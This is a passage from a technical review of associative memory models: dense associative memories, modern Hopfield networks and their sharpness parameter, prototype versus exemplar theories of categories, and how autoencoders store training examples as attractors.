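Each memory can be treated as a hidden unit whose activity depends on its overlap with the image. At small n, the code over these units is distributed, because many are active together and each supports several digits. At n = 30, the code is close to localist, because one unit often determines the classification and many units support only one digit, though many others still support more than one. But the network has 2,000 memories for 10 digits, or about 200 per digit if they divide evenly, so a typical unit represents one way of writing a 3, and no single unit represents the whole category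 "3". Over the pixels, the code is distributed at every n, since each memory is a pattern across the whole image.

The hidden units are more than a figure of speech. Krotov and Hopfield showed that the one-update network is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer. Let A_μ be the overlap of memory μ with the pixels alone, and start every label unit at −ε, a very small number, instead of −1. Switching label unit α from −ε to +ε changes the term for memory μ by about

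$$F(A_\mu + \varepsilon\,\xi_\alpha^\mu) - F(A_\mu - \varepsilon\,\xi_\alpha^\mu) \approx 2\varepsilon\,\xi_\alpha^\mu\,F'(A_\mu)$$

where F′ is the derivative of F. Adding up the memories, multiplying by 1/(2ε) and applying the output function g (here the S-shaped function tanh) gives

$$c_\alpha = g\left(\sum_{\mu} \xi_\alpha^\mu\,F'(A_\mu)\right)$$

The pixel weights lead into the hidden layer, the label weights lead out of it, and F′ is the activation function. The approximation works when the pixels contribute far more to the overlap than the labels do, as is usual with 784 pixels and 10 labels.

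For the rectified square, F′ is proportional to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network is therefore the n = 2 case of this family. ReLU was the most common activation function in deep learning when Krotov and Hopfield wrote their paper. The rectified parabola, n = 3, did slightly better on MNIST and trained somewhat faster, first reaching a 2% error after 158 to 262 passes through the data, compared with 179 to 312 for ReLU.

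The equivalence also weakens the digit experiment as evidence for basins. If a single pass through a feedforward network gives the same results, they can't show that the associative memory settled into a basin.

### Learned memories and attractors

A second difficulty is that prototypes also appear at n = 2, as attractors of the Hebbian networks that McAlister and colleagues studied. The prototypes in the digit experiment are learned weights, and sharpness has opposite effects on the two kinds of prototype.

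The six-unit network from the previous section shows this. It stores three examples, each of which differs from an all-plus prototype in one unit. The new energy has these values:

| State | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each stored example | −44 | −232 |
| Prototype (never stored) | −48 | −192 |

Changing only the power n from 2 to 3 turns one category into three separate memories. At n = 2, the network moves from each example to the prototype. At n = 3, flipping any unit of an example raises the energy, so all three examples are stable and the prototype is unstable.

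In *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, Cowsik and Sriram (2026) found the same trend in images. They stored small clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, started the network at an ankle boot and let it run to a stable state. With a large n or few images per class, the network stayed at that boot. As n fell, it settled instead on a generic boot, then a generic shoe, and finally a nearly blank image common to all the clothes. None of these general images had been stored.

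Their theory treats the data as a family tree. A root pattern produces noisy copies, these produce noisy copies of their own, and the network stores only the last generation. In one case, with n = 3, seven generations and a quarter of the units flipped at each step, they varied the number of branches at each node:

- With 6 branches, only the stored patterns were reliably stable.
- With 15, every level of the tree was stable at once, so categories, subcategories and examples each had a basin, which reached about halfway to the neighbouring levels.
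- With 60, interference removed everything except the root.

More data therefore helps only up to a point unless n also rises. The image experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because it used a single starting picture and the images that emerged on more complicated datasets were blurred.

Both trends occur because raising n reduces the number of memory vectors that take part in each decision. If those vectors are fixed examples, fewer of them are averaged, and the attractor is a single exemplar. If the vectors are learned, each has to carry enough information to identify a digit nearly on its own, so it becomes a prototype that looks like a whole digit.

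Krotov and Hopfield connect their learned memories to basins by arguing that, at large n, an image puts the network close to an energy minimum. One update of the label units is then usually enough to complete the pattern, and further updates would change nothing. This requires each memory to be stable, with a basin at least one flip wide. Their capacity formula guarantees this for random patterns, but digits are not random. They observed settling only with random patterns, which have no categories, because the pixel units were never updated in the experiments that sorted digits into categories.

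### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered slightly, often too little for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. If a sharp network compares whole digits, such small changes shouldn't fool it. Krotov and Hopfield tested this in 2017 on the four networks trained on digits.

In the first, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as a given digit with high confidence. The result still looked like noise at n = 2 and 3, but at n = 20 and 30 it looked like a digit a person could have written. In the second, they changed real test images until they lay on the boundary between two digits. At small n, the boundary images looked like the originals with some speckle, while at n = 30 they looked like two digits morphed together or one digit with a faint trace of another over it.

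They then pushed each image one step past the boundary and showed it to the other networks. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made to fool the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. Its resistance to attacks aimed at itself is much less clear. Each network misclassified about 99% of its own adversarial images, which were constructed to fool it, and the evidence that fooling the n = 30 network requires a visible change is a set of pictures judged by eye. When Krotov and Hopfield put higher powers into otherwise standard deep networks, these resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense memories, so sharpness alone was not sufficient. Dehghani likewise warns against extending the result to every network with a steep activation function.

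Thériault and Tantari's 2024 study offers an explanation. One network generates noisy examples of a hidden pattern, and a second network stores the examples and tries to recover the pattern. The attacker replaces a fraction of the state's units with the values they have in one stored example. If the examples closely resemble the hidden pattern, as prototypes do, the attack achieves nothing, because landing on an example is nearly the right answer. If each example is only weakly related to the pattern, as features are, one of them can drag the state away. For a second network with n = 4, the largest fraction it tolerates in the case they simulated is

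$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\alpha^{1/3}}{1 + \alpha^{1/3}}$$

where α is the number of examples on a suitable scale. The limit is a half at α = 1 and two-thirds at α = 8, and simulations with 1,024 units agreed well. Even a network that relies on features thus becomes harder to fool as it stores more of them.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, gives a worst-case guarantee for recovering stored binary patterns, which is a different task from classifying images. If the patterns are sufficiently separate and the state is inside a basin, the number of update rounds needed grows only as the logarithm of N. Gaikwad also claims that recovery tolerates an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the units in every round, up to about 1/(2n) when few patterns are stored, or one unit in six at n = 3. However, the inequality behind this claim shows only that errors stay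 below half the units while the attack continues, not that they disappear.

### How far a basin reaches

In *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, Sumedha and Singh (2026) calculated how the landscape around one random memory changes with the power. Free energy combines the energy with the effect of noise, and without noise it reduces to the average energy at each degree of overlap. Write m for the overlap divided by N, so that m = 1 is perfect recall and m = 0 is no resemblance. The level points of the landscape satisfy

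$$m = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m^{\,n-1}}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{K}{N^{n-1}}$$

where erf is the error function from the previous section and α now measures the load.

At n = 2, the minimum at m = 0 disappears once the load is low enough, and every starting state then leads toward the memory or its mirror image. For every higher power, m = 0 remains a minimum however low the load, so a state that resembles the memory too little never reaches it. Recall becomes more exact as the power rises. As the load falls, the retrieval minimum first appears at m = 0.85 for n = 3 and at m = 0.98 for n = 10. But the basin around this minimum shrinks as the power rises. Solving the equation at α = 0.01 shows that recall requires a starting overlap of at least about 0.13 for n = 3, 0.36 for n = 4 and 0.80 for n = 10.

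This comparison holds α fixed, so a higher power means more patterns. For 100 units, α = 0.01 is 100 patterns at n = 3 and 10,000 at n = 4. With the number of patterns fixed at 2,000, the required overlap falls from about 0.64 at n = 3 to 0.24 at n = 4 and 0.18 at n = 5. These figures are rough because the equation omits the (2n − 3)!! factor in Krotov and Hopfield's crosstalk. Basins therefore narrow when a network uses its extra capacity, not from sharpness alone.

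All of this assumes that the basins can be located from the energy. In a later, continuous version of the model, published by Krotov and Hopfield in 2020, they sometimes can't. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2024), in *Associative memory and dead neurons*, traced the problem to "dead" units, whose output stops responding to their input. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero whether its internal state is −1 or −5. The energy depends on the unit's state only through its output, so it is flat across all negative states. It therefore can't be used to determine where the unit will come to rest, whether that resting state is stable, or which basin the flat region belongs to.

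The equations of motion settle these questions. A dead unit drifts to a value set by the rest of the network, and if the resting state is stable, the whole flat region lies in its basin, so it can hold only one memory. Fanaskov and Oseledets also constructed modified dynamics with the same resting states and an energy without these flat regions, though the basins can differ from the original ones. They add that most users run such models for only one or a few steps, so the energy is useful mainly as reassurance that stable states exist.

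## How sharpness sets the breadth of a category in softmax retrieval

In a dense associative memory, a higher power n makes the closest memory count for more. The modern Hopfield network instead controls sharpness with a number β, which can be changed during recall without changing the stored memories. Depending on β, the same memories can act as one broad category, several narrower ones, or separate individuals.

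### The energy and its update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, let the units take any real value and replaced the power with an exponential. For K stored patterns, each a vector ξ^μ, and a state x, the energy is, apart from a constant,

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} e^{\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x}$$

The logarithm lowers the energy where x overlaps strongly with stored patterns, and the squared length keeps x from growing forever. To update, the network gives each pattern a weight and moves to the weighted average:

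$$p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x}}{\sum_{\nu} e^{\beta\,\xi^{\nu}\cdot x}}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = \sum_{\mu} p_\mu\,\xi^{\mu}$$

The softmax, which transformer attention also uses, turns overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1. If one pattern's overlap exceeds another's by 1, its weight is e^β times as large, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 10.

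The energy can't rise under this rule. The logarithmic term is convex, so its tangent at the current state never lies above it. Replacing the term with its tangent gives a bowl that touches the energy at the current state and lies on or above it everywhere else. The bottom of that bowl is the weighted average. Villatoro (2026), in *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics*, shows that each update lowers the energy by at least half the square of the distance moved.

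Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point:

- If a pattern is well separated from the rest, there is a fixed point very close to it.
- If several patterns resemble one another and differ from the rest, there is a fixed point near their average. Ramsauer and colleagues call it a metastable state, although nearby states do converge to it.
- If no pattern stands out, there is one fixed point near the average of everything.

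A pattern's separation is its overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other pattern. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially as β times this separation grows, so a single update is often enough. For random patterns of equal length, the number the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. In one worked example, the capacity formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions but tens of billions in 100. This guarantee doesn't extend to the similar members of a category.

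### Four memories, three groupings

Four patterns in two dimensions are enough to produce all three kinds of fixed point. Store (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), which form a close pair on the right and another on the left. Because the four patterns are all the combinations of ±2 and ±1, the update separates into one equation for each coordinate:

$$x^{\text{new}} = 2\tanh(2\beta x), \qquad y^{\text{new}} = \tanh(\beta y)$$

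For small z, tanh z is nearly z, so an update multiplies a small x by about 4β and a small y by about β. When β is below 0.25, both coordinates shrink to zero and there is one basin. Between 0.25 and 1, x moves away from zero while y still shrinks, which gives two basins. Above 1, y moves away from zero too, and each memory has its own basin. The table follows a single starting state, (0.5, 0.8):

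| β | Number of basins | Where (0.5, 0.8) ends | Weights of the patterns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | (0, 0) | 25% for each of the four |
| 0.5 | 2 | (1.92, 0) | 49% for each pattern on the right, 1% for each on the left |
| 2 | 4 | (2.00, 0.96) | 98% for (2, 1), 2% for (2, −1) |

At β = 0.5, the network has a category "right" whose attractor is a prototype that was not among the stored patterns. At β = 2, it has four attractors, one for each exemplar. As β increases, the number of basins changes abruptly, but the attractors move gradually. At β = 0.3, just after the first split, they are at (±1.32, 0), well short of the pair averages at (±2, 0).

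The basins here are half-planes and then quadrants, because tanh never changes the sign of a coordinate, so the state can't cross an axis. Other sets of patterns don't have this symmetry, and long steps could carry a state over a ridge, as in the double well. Villatoro proves that this can't happen in part of each basin. That part is the connected region around the attractor where the energy is below the level at which the region would first touch another point with zero gradient. Every state in this region reaches the attractor, whether it flows smoothly downhill or jumps by the softmax update. In his two-dimensional experiments, the smooth and stepwise rules disagreed at 12,727 grid points, all of them above this level.

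### When a group splits

The thresholds of 0.25 and 1 follow from a rule that *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks* (Schimmenti and Ciarchi, 2026) derives for any set of patterns. A fixed point is stable while the weighted variance of the patterns around it is below 1/β in every direction. The variance of all four patterns along x is 4, so their common average loses stability at β = 1/4. Within a pair, the variance along y is 1, so the pair splits at β = 1. The network therefore merges patterns whose spread is smaller than 1/√β and can separate those whose spread is larger.

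The symmetric split is a special case. If the stored patterns aren't centred on zero, their average is generally not a fixed point, and the single attractor moves as β rises before others appear. The overlap also favours long vectors, so at high β a pattern with large values can attract states that are closer to another pattern. Schimmenti and Ciarchi correct for this by comparing distances instead of overlaps.

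Not every set of memories passes through an intermediate grouping. Random patterns go almost directly from one common attractor to separate memories. For patterns in groups, the outcome depends on how similar the members are. For example, suppose there are eight groups of ten unit-length patterns, with a similarity of 0.1 between groups. If the similarity within a group is 0.9, Schimmenti and Ciarchi's approximate formulas give a group average as the lowest-energy state for β between about 6 and 51. If it is 0.3, the formulas never give a group average as the lowest-energy state, which changes directly from the average of all the patterns to a single pattern at a β of about 10.

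The theory was also tested on real data. With ten handwritten digits, one of each kind, compressed by an image autoencoder, the common attractor split at about the predicted β, and the digits then mostly separated one by one. A memory with only one example per digit can't form digit categories, so this run mainly tests the first threshold. The gene-activity profiles of blood cell types gave a richer sequence of splits, in which related types separated in stages, much as standard hierarchical clustering would divide them.

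The idea of moving between levels of a hierarchy without relearning is older than the softmax network. The survey *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017) describes earlier theoretical work in which changing the threshold of all units equally moved a network through these levels. Lowering the power n, as Cowsik and Sriram did with their clothing images, has a similar effect.

### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

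Psychologists have long disagreed about what people store when they learn a category. According to prototype theory, which owes much to Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, people store a summary of what members are typically like and recognise a dog by its resemblance to that summary. According to exemplar theory, they store the individual dogs they have met and compare a new animal with all of them.

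In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of a few dot patterns. People then sorted the undistorted originals, which they had never seen, about as well as the patterns they had practised on. This result seems to favour prototypes, but exemplar theorists reply that an original resembles many stored examples at once, so a memory containing only examples would also sort it well.

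Hierarchy is harder to explain with exemplar theory. People can think of the same animal as a cocker spaniel, a dog or a mammal, and can infer that it has mammary glands without having learned this separately for each species. If they store only memories of individual animals, it isn't obvious where these levels come from.

*Retrieval of Hierarchically-Organized Concepts in a Recurrent Memory System* (Ralston and Sloutsky, 2025) answers this objection with the softmax network. In a typical exemplar model, the probability of the response "dog" is the item's total similarity to stored dogs divided by its total similarity to everything stored. If similarity grows exponentially with overlap, this division gives each stored example a softmax weight, and the model uses these weights to average the examples' category labels. Using the same weights to average the examples themselves, labels included,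 is exactly one update of a modern Hopfield network. The sharpness β corresponds to the parameter usually called sensitivity in exemplar models.

Ordinary exemplar models stop after that update. Ralston and Sloutsky repeated it until the state stopped changing, which turns the memory into a network with attractor basins.

### Sixty items at fifty values of β

Ralston and Sloutsky's artificial data had 60 items in three broad categories, each divided into two narrow categories of ten. Two items had a similarity of 0.8 if they shared a narrow category and 0.6 if they shared only a broad one. The memory held ten noisy copies of each item, with a parameter κ that was higher when there was less noise. For each of 50 values of β, they started the network at each of the 60 true items and grouped the items that reached the same stable point.

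They then repeated the procedure with the vectors of 60 English words for positive and negative emotions, European and Asian countries, and breakfast and dinner foods. The vectors came from GloVe and Word2Vec, two older systems that represent each word by 300 numbers computed from its use in large collections of text.

To compare the network's groups with the true categories, they used normalized mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the scores they report as the best over all values of β:

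| Stored items | Three broad categories | Six narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, κ = 200 or higher | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial, κ = 100 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Artificial, κ = 50 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Artificial, κ = 25 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| GloVe words | 1 | 0.93 |
| Word2Vec words | 1 | 0.85 |

When the network recovered a category, the stable point was usually close to the average of the category's members. The network found all three broad categories even at κ = 50, where noise leaves a stored copy with a cosine similarity of only about 0.57 to the item it came from (1 would mean the same direction).

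The scores for the narrow categories are high partly because a network that found only the three broad categories would already score 0.76 against the six narrow ones, so 0.79 is barely an improvement. For the same reason, the 0.24 at κ = 50 can't be a best score, since the network found the broad categories there. GloVe scored 0.93 because it got everything right except that it left positive and negative emotions merged. Word2Vec separated the emotions and the foods but not the two groups of countries. In the categories that failed to split correctly, single words broke away one after another as β rose, without first forming a narrower group.

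### What the attention weights contributed

The raw word vectors contained little hierarchy, and words from different categories often had similar vectors. Ralston and Sloutsky therefore multiplied each of the 300 dimensions by an attention weight. They trained these weights to bring the similarity of two words to 1 if the words shared a narrow category and to −1 if they didn't.

The narrow results are weak evidence that categories emerge from retrieval, because the training used the narrow labels and the test used the same 60 words. The successes therefore show mainly that the training worked. Some errors remained because 300 weights weren't enough to separate every category.

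The broad results are more informative. Training pushed joy away from anger just as hard as from Germany, so the labels did not indicate that emotions belong together. The network grouped them anyway, which means the similarity must have come from the word vectors. The labels could still have helped indirectly by suppressing dimensions on which all 60 words were alike, and the test was easy because emotions, countries and foods are so different.

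Exemplar theorists can fairly reply that their models have always included attention to the features that distinguish categories. But then the account of hierarchy must explain how people learn that attention, and the simulation sets it using the answers.

### What this does to the dispute

The simulation shows that a memory containing only examples can return prototypes at different levels. So people who behave as though they have a prototype in mind need not have stored one. This removes one argument against exemplar theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true, because Ralston and Sloutsky did not fit the model to human data.

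A model that behaves like an exemplar theory at high β and a prototype theory at low β also makes the two theories harder to tell apart, because it can fit either kind of result unless something other than the result determines β. Ralston and Sloutsky suggest that β could depend on inhibition between neurons, or on the overall amount of attention, since doubling every attention weight has the same effect as doubling β. Experiments could test the role of attention by varying people's overall attention and checking whether they recall broader or narrower categories, but the effects of such changes aren't yet known.

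There may also be no single β that gives every category the breadth at which people normally use it. By the variance rule, a category whose members are spread twice as widely splits at a quarter of the β, so a β low enough to keep a loose category such as "furniture" together may merge several tight ones. The emotions in GloVe and the countries in Word2Vec are small examples of this problem.

Some groupings don't depend on similarity. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (Burns, 2024) cites an experiment in which people saw arbitrary images in an order generated by a random walk on a network with tightly linked communities. Their brain activity came to reflect the communities, which were unrelated to how the images looked. Burns's model adds links between memories to the softmax update, so that recalling one memory partly activates its neighbours. Changing the balance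 between recalling a memory and recalling its neighbours widens or narrows the group without changing β.

### Kernel width and noise

So far, β has controlled only the kernel width, which is how far each memory's influence extends. "Temperature" can also mean the level of random noise in the state, and *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory* (Petrova, Polyachenko and State, 2026) separates this noise from kernel width. For patterns of equal length, the softmax energy gives each memory a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve that never falls to zero. Widening the kernel merges neighbouring basins, whereas noise above a critical level drives the state away from its stored memory.

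They calculate this level for e^(αN) random patterns in N dimensions. Without noise, retrieval works up to α = 0.5. At a noise temperature of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.15 by their formula, and the state's average alignment with its memory falls from 1 to 0.78. In 100 dimensions, the lower limit reduces the maximum number of patterns from about 5 × 10²¹ to about 3 million. *Thermal Robustness of Retrieval in Dense Associative Memories* (Petrova, 2026) maps the same transition by simulation. At the highest loads, the number of patterns restricted the simulations to about 24 dimensions, so the boundary there is approximate.

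Both papers also study a kernel that drops to zero at a fixed distance. Below a certain load, no other memory is close enough to interfere, and the papers describe retrieval as perfect at any temperature. It is perfect in the sense that the state can't escape, because the energy outside the kernel is effectively infinite, but noise still lowers the state's alignment with the memory. In their main example, a memory attracts only cues whose alignment with it is at least 0.71, whereas a Gaussian kernel assigns every cue to some basin. Widening the finite-range kernel can also create extra minima between the patterns before the basins merge.

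In *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, Alswaidan and Varner (2026) add noise of temperature 1/β to the softmax update, so the softmax and the noise have the same temperature. They report that with 100 images of the digit 3 in memory, the state stays in one basin at β = 2,000 but crosses between basins at β = 200. Their evidence is a diversity score, one minus the average cosine similarity between samples from a single run, which rises from 0.282 at β = 2,000 to 0.796 at β = 200.

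Noise alone would produce those numbers. The images have length 1 and 784 pixels, so the noise adds about 784/β to the squared length of a state. For a state that never leaves its image, the expected diversity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 784/\beta}$$

which is 0.282 at β = 2,000 and 0.797 at β = 200. The scores therefore give no sign that any run left its basin. At β = 200, the samples are consistent with a stored image under noise about twice its length, which is not a broader category of 3s.

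### Keeping basins apart

In *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Zhao and Tang (2026) try to keep patterns from merging by passing them through a nonlinear function before comparing them, and they change the update to match. With 500 small colour photographs in memory, their network recovered the right image from a noisy copy after one update in 92% of trials, compared with 3% for the ordinary softmax network. Both networks used β = 1.

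Part of that gap comes from scale. Multiplying every pattern by 10 multiplies the overlaps by 100, which sharpens retrieval just as a larger β would. When Zhao and Tang normalised the overlaps, the ordinary network's limit rose from fewer than 10 photographs to 870, while their network's reached 5,000. In another comparison that matched the scale of the overlaps in both networks, theirs still recovered 91% of 500 photographs and the ordinary one recovered 3%. The new method seems to help, but a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the patterns.

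*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) replaces the softmax competition between hidden units with a simple threshold. In a two-layer softmax network, each hidden unit holds one memory, and at high β only one unit stays active, which makes the code localist. The threshold allows a distributed code instead. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, a network with only 50 hidden units had 57,913 different stable states for them. Nearly every image therefore had its own attractor, and no basin represented the category "6". The hidden codes of different 6s still overlapped, so the distributed code could carry information about the category.

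## How depth and width turn training examples into attractors in autoencoders

An autoencoder is a feedforward network trained to reproduce its input, usually for the compact code it forms along the way. Unlike Hopfield, dense and softmax memories, it has no update rule designed to settle into a stable state. But its output has the same format as its input, so we can feed the output back in and treat each full pass through the network as one update. Under the right conditions, the network then works as an associative memory, and the number of training examples it can store depends heavily on its number of layers.

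### Why fitting an example isn't enough

If training succeeds perfectly, f(x) = x for every training example, and each example is a fixed point. Whether it attracts nearby states depends on what the network does to inputs it never saw. Suppose the training examples are the numbers +1 and −1. Three maps fit both of them exactly:

- f(x) = x leaves every number where it is, so nothing attracts anything.
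- f(x) = x + ½(x − x³), the double-well map from the first section, has slope 0 at both examples and pulls nearby states in.
- f(x) = x − ½(x − x³) has slope 2 at both examples and pushes nearby states away. A start at 0.9 moves to 0.81, then 0.68, and finally to 0, which was not in the training data.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied which of these behaviours training produces in overparameterised autoencoders, which have far more weights than they need to fit their data. They trained one network, with 10 layers of 1,024 units, to reproduce 500 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels from the ImageNet collection with an error below 10⁻⁸. All 500 passed the eigenvalue test for attractors.

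They then ran the network from 60,000 other starting points: 40,000 photographs it had not seen and 20,000 images of random noise. They found no end states other than the 500 training photographs. By contrast, McAlister and colleagues found many spurious attractors in their Hopfield network. Autoencoders can also have spurious attractors, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in smaller ones trained on 100 pictures.

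The network could also repair damaged photographs, and its success rate stayed well above chance when half of the image was corrupted. In the failures shown in the paper, the network converged to a different training photograph with similar content.

A single pass through an autoencoder may not reveal its attractors. Another network stored 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. When given 58,000 digits it had not seen, it first produced what looked like a good copy of each, but repeated passes turned each copy into one of the 2,000 training digits. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), a forerunner of this work, describes an extreme case called "superattractors", in which one pass takes an arbitrary image straight to a training example.

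### A hundred digits at seven depths

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained 21 autoencoders of different sizes on the same 100 MNIST digits and counted how many digits became attractors in each.

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 26 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
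| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

All of these networks reached the same tiny training error, so the differences in how many digits they store come from how they treat inputs near the digits. The number of weights doesn't explain the differences either. The network with 31 layers of 128 units has roughly 690,000 weights and stores 92 digits, while the one with a single layer of 512 units has roughly 800,000 and stores none. Width matters most at intermediate depths. With 11 layers, quadrupling the width raises the number of stored digits from 2 to 24, but with 31 layers even the narrowest network stores nearly all of them.

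The eigenvalues fit this pattern. As depth and width increased, the largest eigenvalue at a typical digit moved closer to zero, which means the network contracted more strongly around its training examples.

Other training choices can matter as much as depth. An autoencoder with 11 hidden layers of 256 units and the activation function cos x − x, trained on 100 small pictures, had 5 attractors under plain gradient descent and 100 under Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight. With another activation function, widening the range of the random starting weights reduced the count from 78 to 13.

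Depth can also hinder training. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained autoencoders on patterns from the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The autoencoders usually learned the overall magnetisation first and the energy later, but deep ones trained at moderate or high learning rates stalled before learning either.

### The one-example theorem

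The mathematics is complete only for an autoencoder with a single training example x, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues take to have length 1. Their simplest network has one hidden layer of k units with activation function φ. They start it with identical hidden units whose weights already point along x. Training preserves this arrangement, so the whole network reduces to

$$f(z) = k\,u\,\varphi(v\,x\cdot z)\;x$$

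where u and v are single numbers. Every output is a multiple of x, and a perfect fit requires k u φ(v) = 1. The Jacobian at x then has only one eigenvalue that can differ from zero:

$$\lambda = \frac{v\,\varphi'(v)}{\varphi(v)}$$

In their worked example, φ is the sigmoid function, there are two hidden units, and u and v both start at 1. Training ends at u ≈ 0.697 and v ≈ 0.929, which gives λ ≈ 0.263. Each pass shrinks a small error to about a quarter of its size, and 11 passes shrink it a millionfold. A network they trained by ordinary gradient descent gave the same λ to three decimals.

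The formula also shows that fitting an example exactly does not make it an attractor. The same network with v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19 reproduces x just as exactly, but λ is about −1.76, so a small error grows and changes sign at every pass. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that infinitely many such solutions exist for a broad class of activation functions. Training therefore has to reach a solution that shrinks errors, and in the theorem this depends on the starting values. The theorem also requires the weights to be aligned with the example before training begins, whereas real networks start with random weights.

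Depth matters because, by the chain rule, the Jacobian of a deep network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. With one unit per layer and the activation function φ(z) = zᵐ, λ is m raised to the number of hidden layers. If m = 0.9, λ is 0.9 with one hidden layer, 0.35 with ten and 0.04 with thirty. If m = 1.1, thirty layers raise it to about 17. Depth therefore amplifies the layers' contraction or expansion, and it creates attractors only if the layers contract on balance. Width makes no difference with this activation function, but with φ(z) = e²ᶻ, going from one hidden unit to three lowers λ from 0.60 to 0.16.

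A similar multiplication lets small networks store sequences. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to return the next digit in a list instead of the same digit, with the last digit leading back to the first. The loop is an attractor if one full lap shrinks small displacements, even if some steps stretch them. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored all 100 digits as a loop, although it could not store any of them individually. Digits of every kind then share a basin, so members of a basin don't have to resemble one another.

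### How many basins and how large

The table counts attractors but doesn't show how far their basins extend. The eigenvalue test can't show this either, because it is local. In the double well, the map f(x) = x + c(x − x³) has slope 0.8 at +1 when c = 0.1 and slope 0 when c = 0.5. The second map contracts much more strongly near +1, but the boundary between the two basins is at 0 in both.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used damaged photographs to test how far basins extend, but only in the 500-photograph network, at one depth and one width. They therefore have no evidence that deeper networks have larger basins. If anything, basins that fill the whole space must shrink on average as their number grows. When 60,000 starting points end at 500 photographs, each photograph receives an average of 120, and with 1,000 photographs the average would be 60.

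Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, measured how basin size changes with the length of the input vectors rather than with depth. Their theory treats the limit of infinitely wide layers, where training barely changes each weight and one can calculate the trained network exactly. For several training examples, the theory covers two-layer networks.

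When the input vectors are short, they reach only the middle of the sigmoid, which is nearly a straight line. A straight-line map that returns every example unchanged also preserves the differences between examples, so with n examples, at least n − 1 of the map's eigenvalues equal 1 and the examples can fail to be attractors. In simulations with 10-dimensional inputs of length 1, networks trained on 2, 5 and 8 examples had 10%, 40% and 70% of their eigenvalues near 1, as predicted. With long inputs, the sigmoid flattens out and the largest eigenvalue falls towards ½. The theory gives a rough condition under which the map can stay nearly straight up to an input length of about 11 in 32 dimensions and 56 for a 784-pixel digit.

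One test of basin size added noise to the training examples and checked whether the network recovered them within 50 passes. With longer inputs, the network could recover the examples from more noise. Part of that gain is only a change of scale, because lengthening the inputs also moves the examples apart, so noise of a given size covers less of the distance between them.

Basins can also extend infinitely far in some directions. Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, prove this for networks in which no layer is wider than the input, at least one layer loses information, and the activation function never decreases. (The abstract has "bounded" where the theorem has "unbounded".) The networks in the table meet these conditions. Even the widest reduces 784 pixel values to 512 numbers in its first layer, so an image can change in at least 272 independent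 directions without affecting that layer's output. However large such a change is, the network's output stays the same and the image remains in the same basin.

This limits a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that in high dimensions each basin is roughly the set of images closer to its training example than to any other. Their network, trained on 500 photographs, recovered damaged images about as often as a search for the nearest training photograph did, which fits the conjecture. But if other examples surround a training example on every side, the region closest to it is bounded, while its basin in a narrow network must extend to infinity.

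### From one basin to many

A map that shrank the distance between every pair of states would have only one basin, because applying a map doesn't change the distance between two fixed points. A network with two attractors must therefore stretch the space somewhere between them, as the double-well map does at 0, where its slope is 1.5.

Before training, a deep autoencoder can have a single basin, which training then has to divide into several. In *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU autoencoders with no bias terms and random weights of variance σ²/n, where n is the number of inputs to a layer. If σ is below 1 and the network is deep enough, then with overwhelming probability every input ends at zero. For a single typical input, the threshold is higher, at σ² = 2. At σ² = 1, for example, each layer shrinks a small disturbance to about 71%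 of its size, so thirty layers shrink it to about 0.003%.

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues studied that division in the compact code in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025). An autoencoder's encoder E turns an image into a code z of k numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into an image. Decoding and re-encoding gives a map f(z) = E(D(z)) from codes to codes. They call the arrows from each z to f(z) the latent vector field. If the Jacobian of f is symmetric, as it can be when the encoder and decoder share weights, the field is the negative gradient of an energy function.

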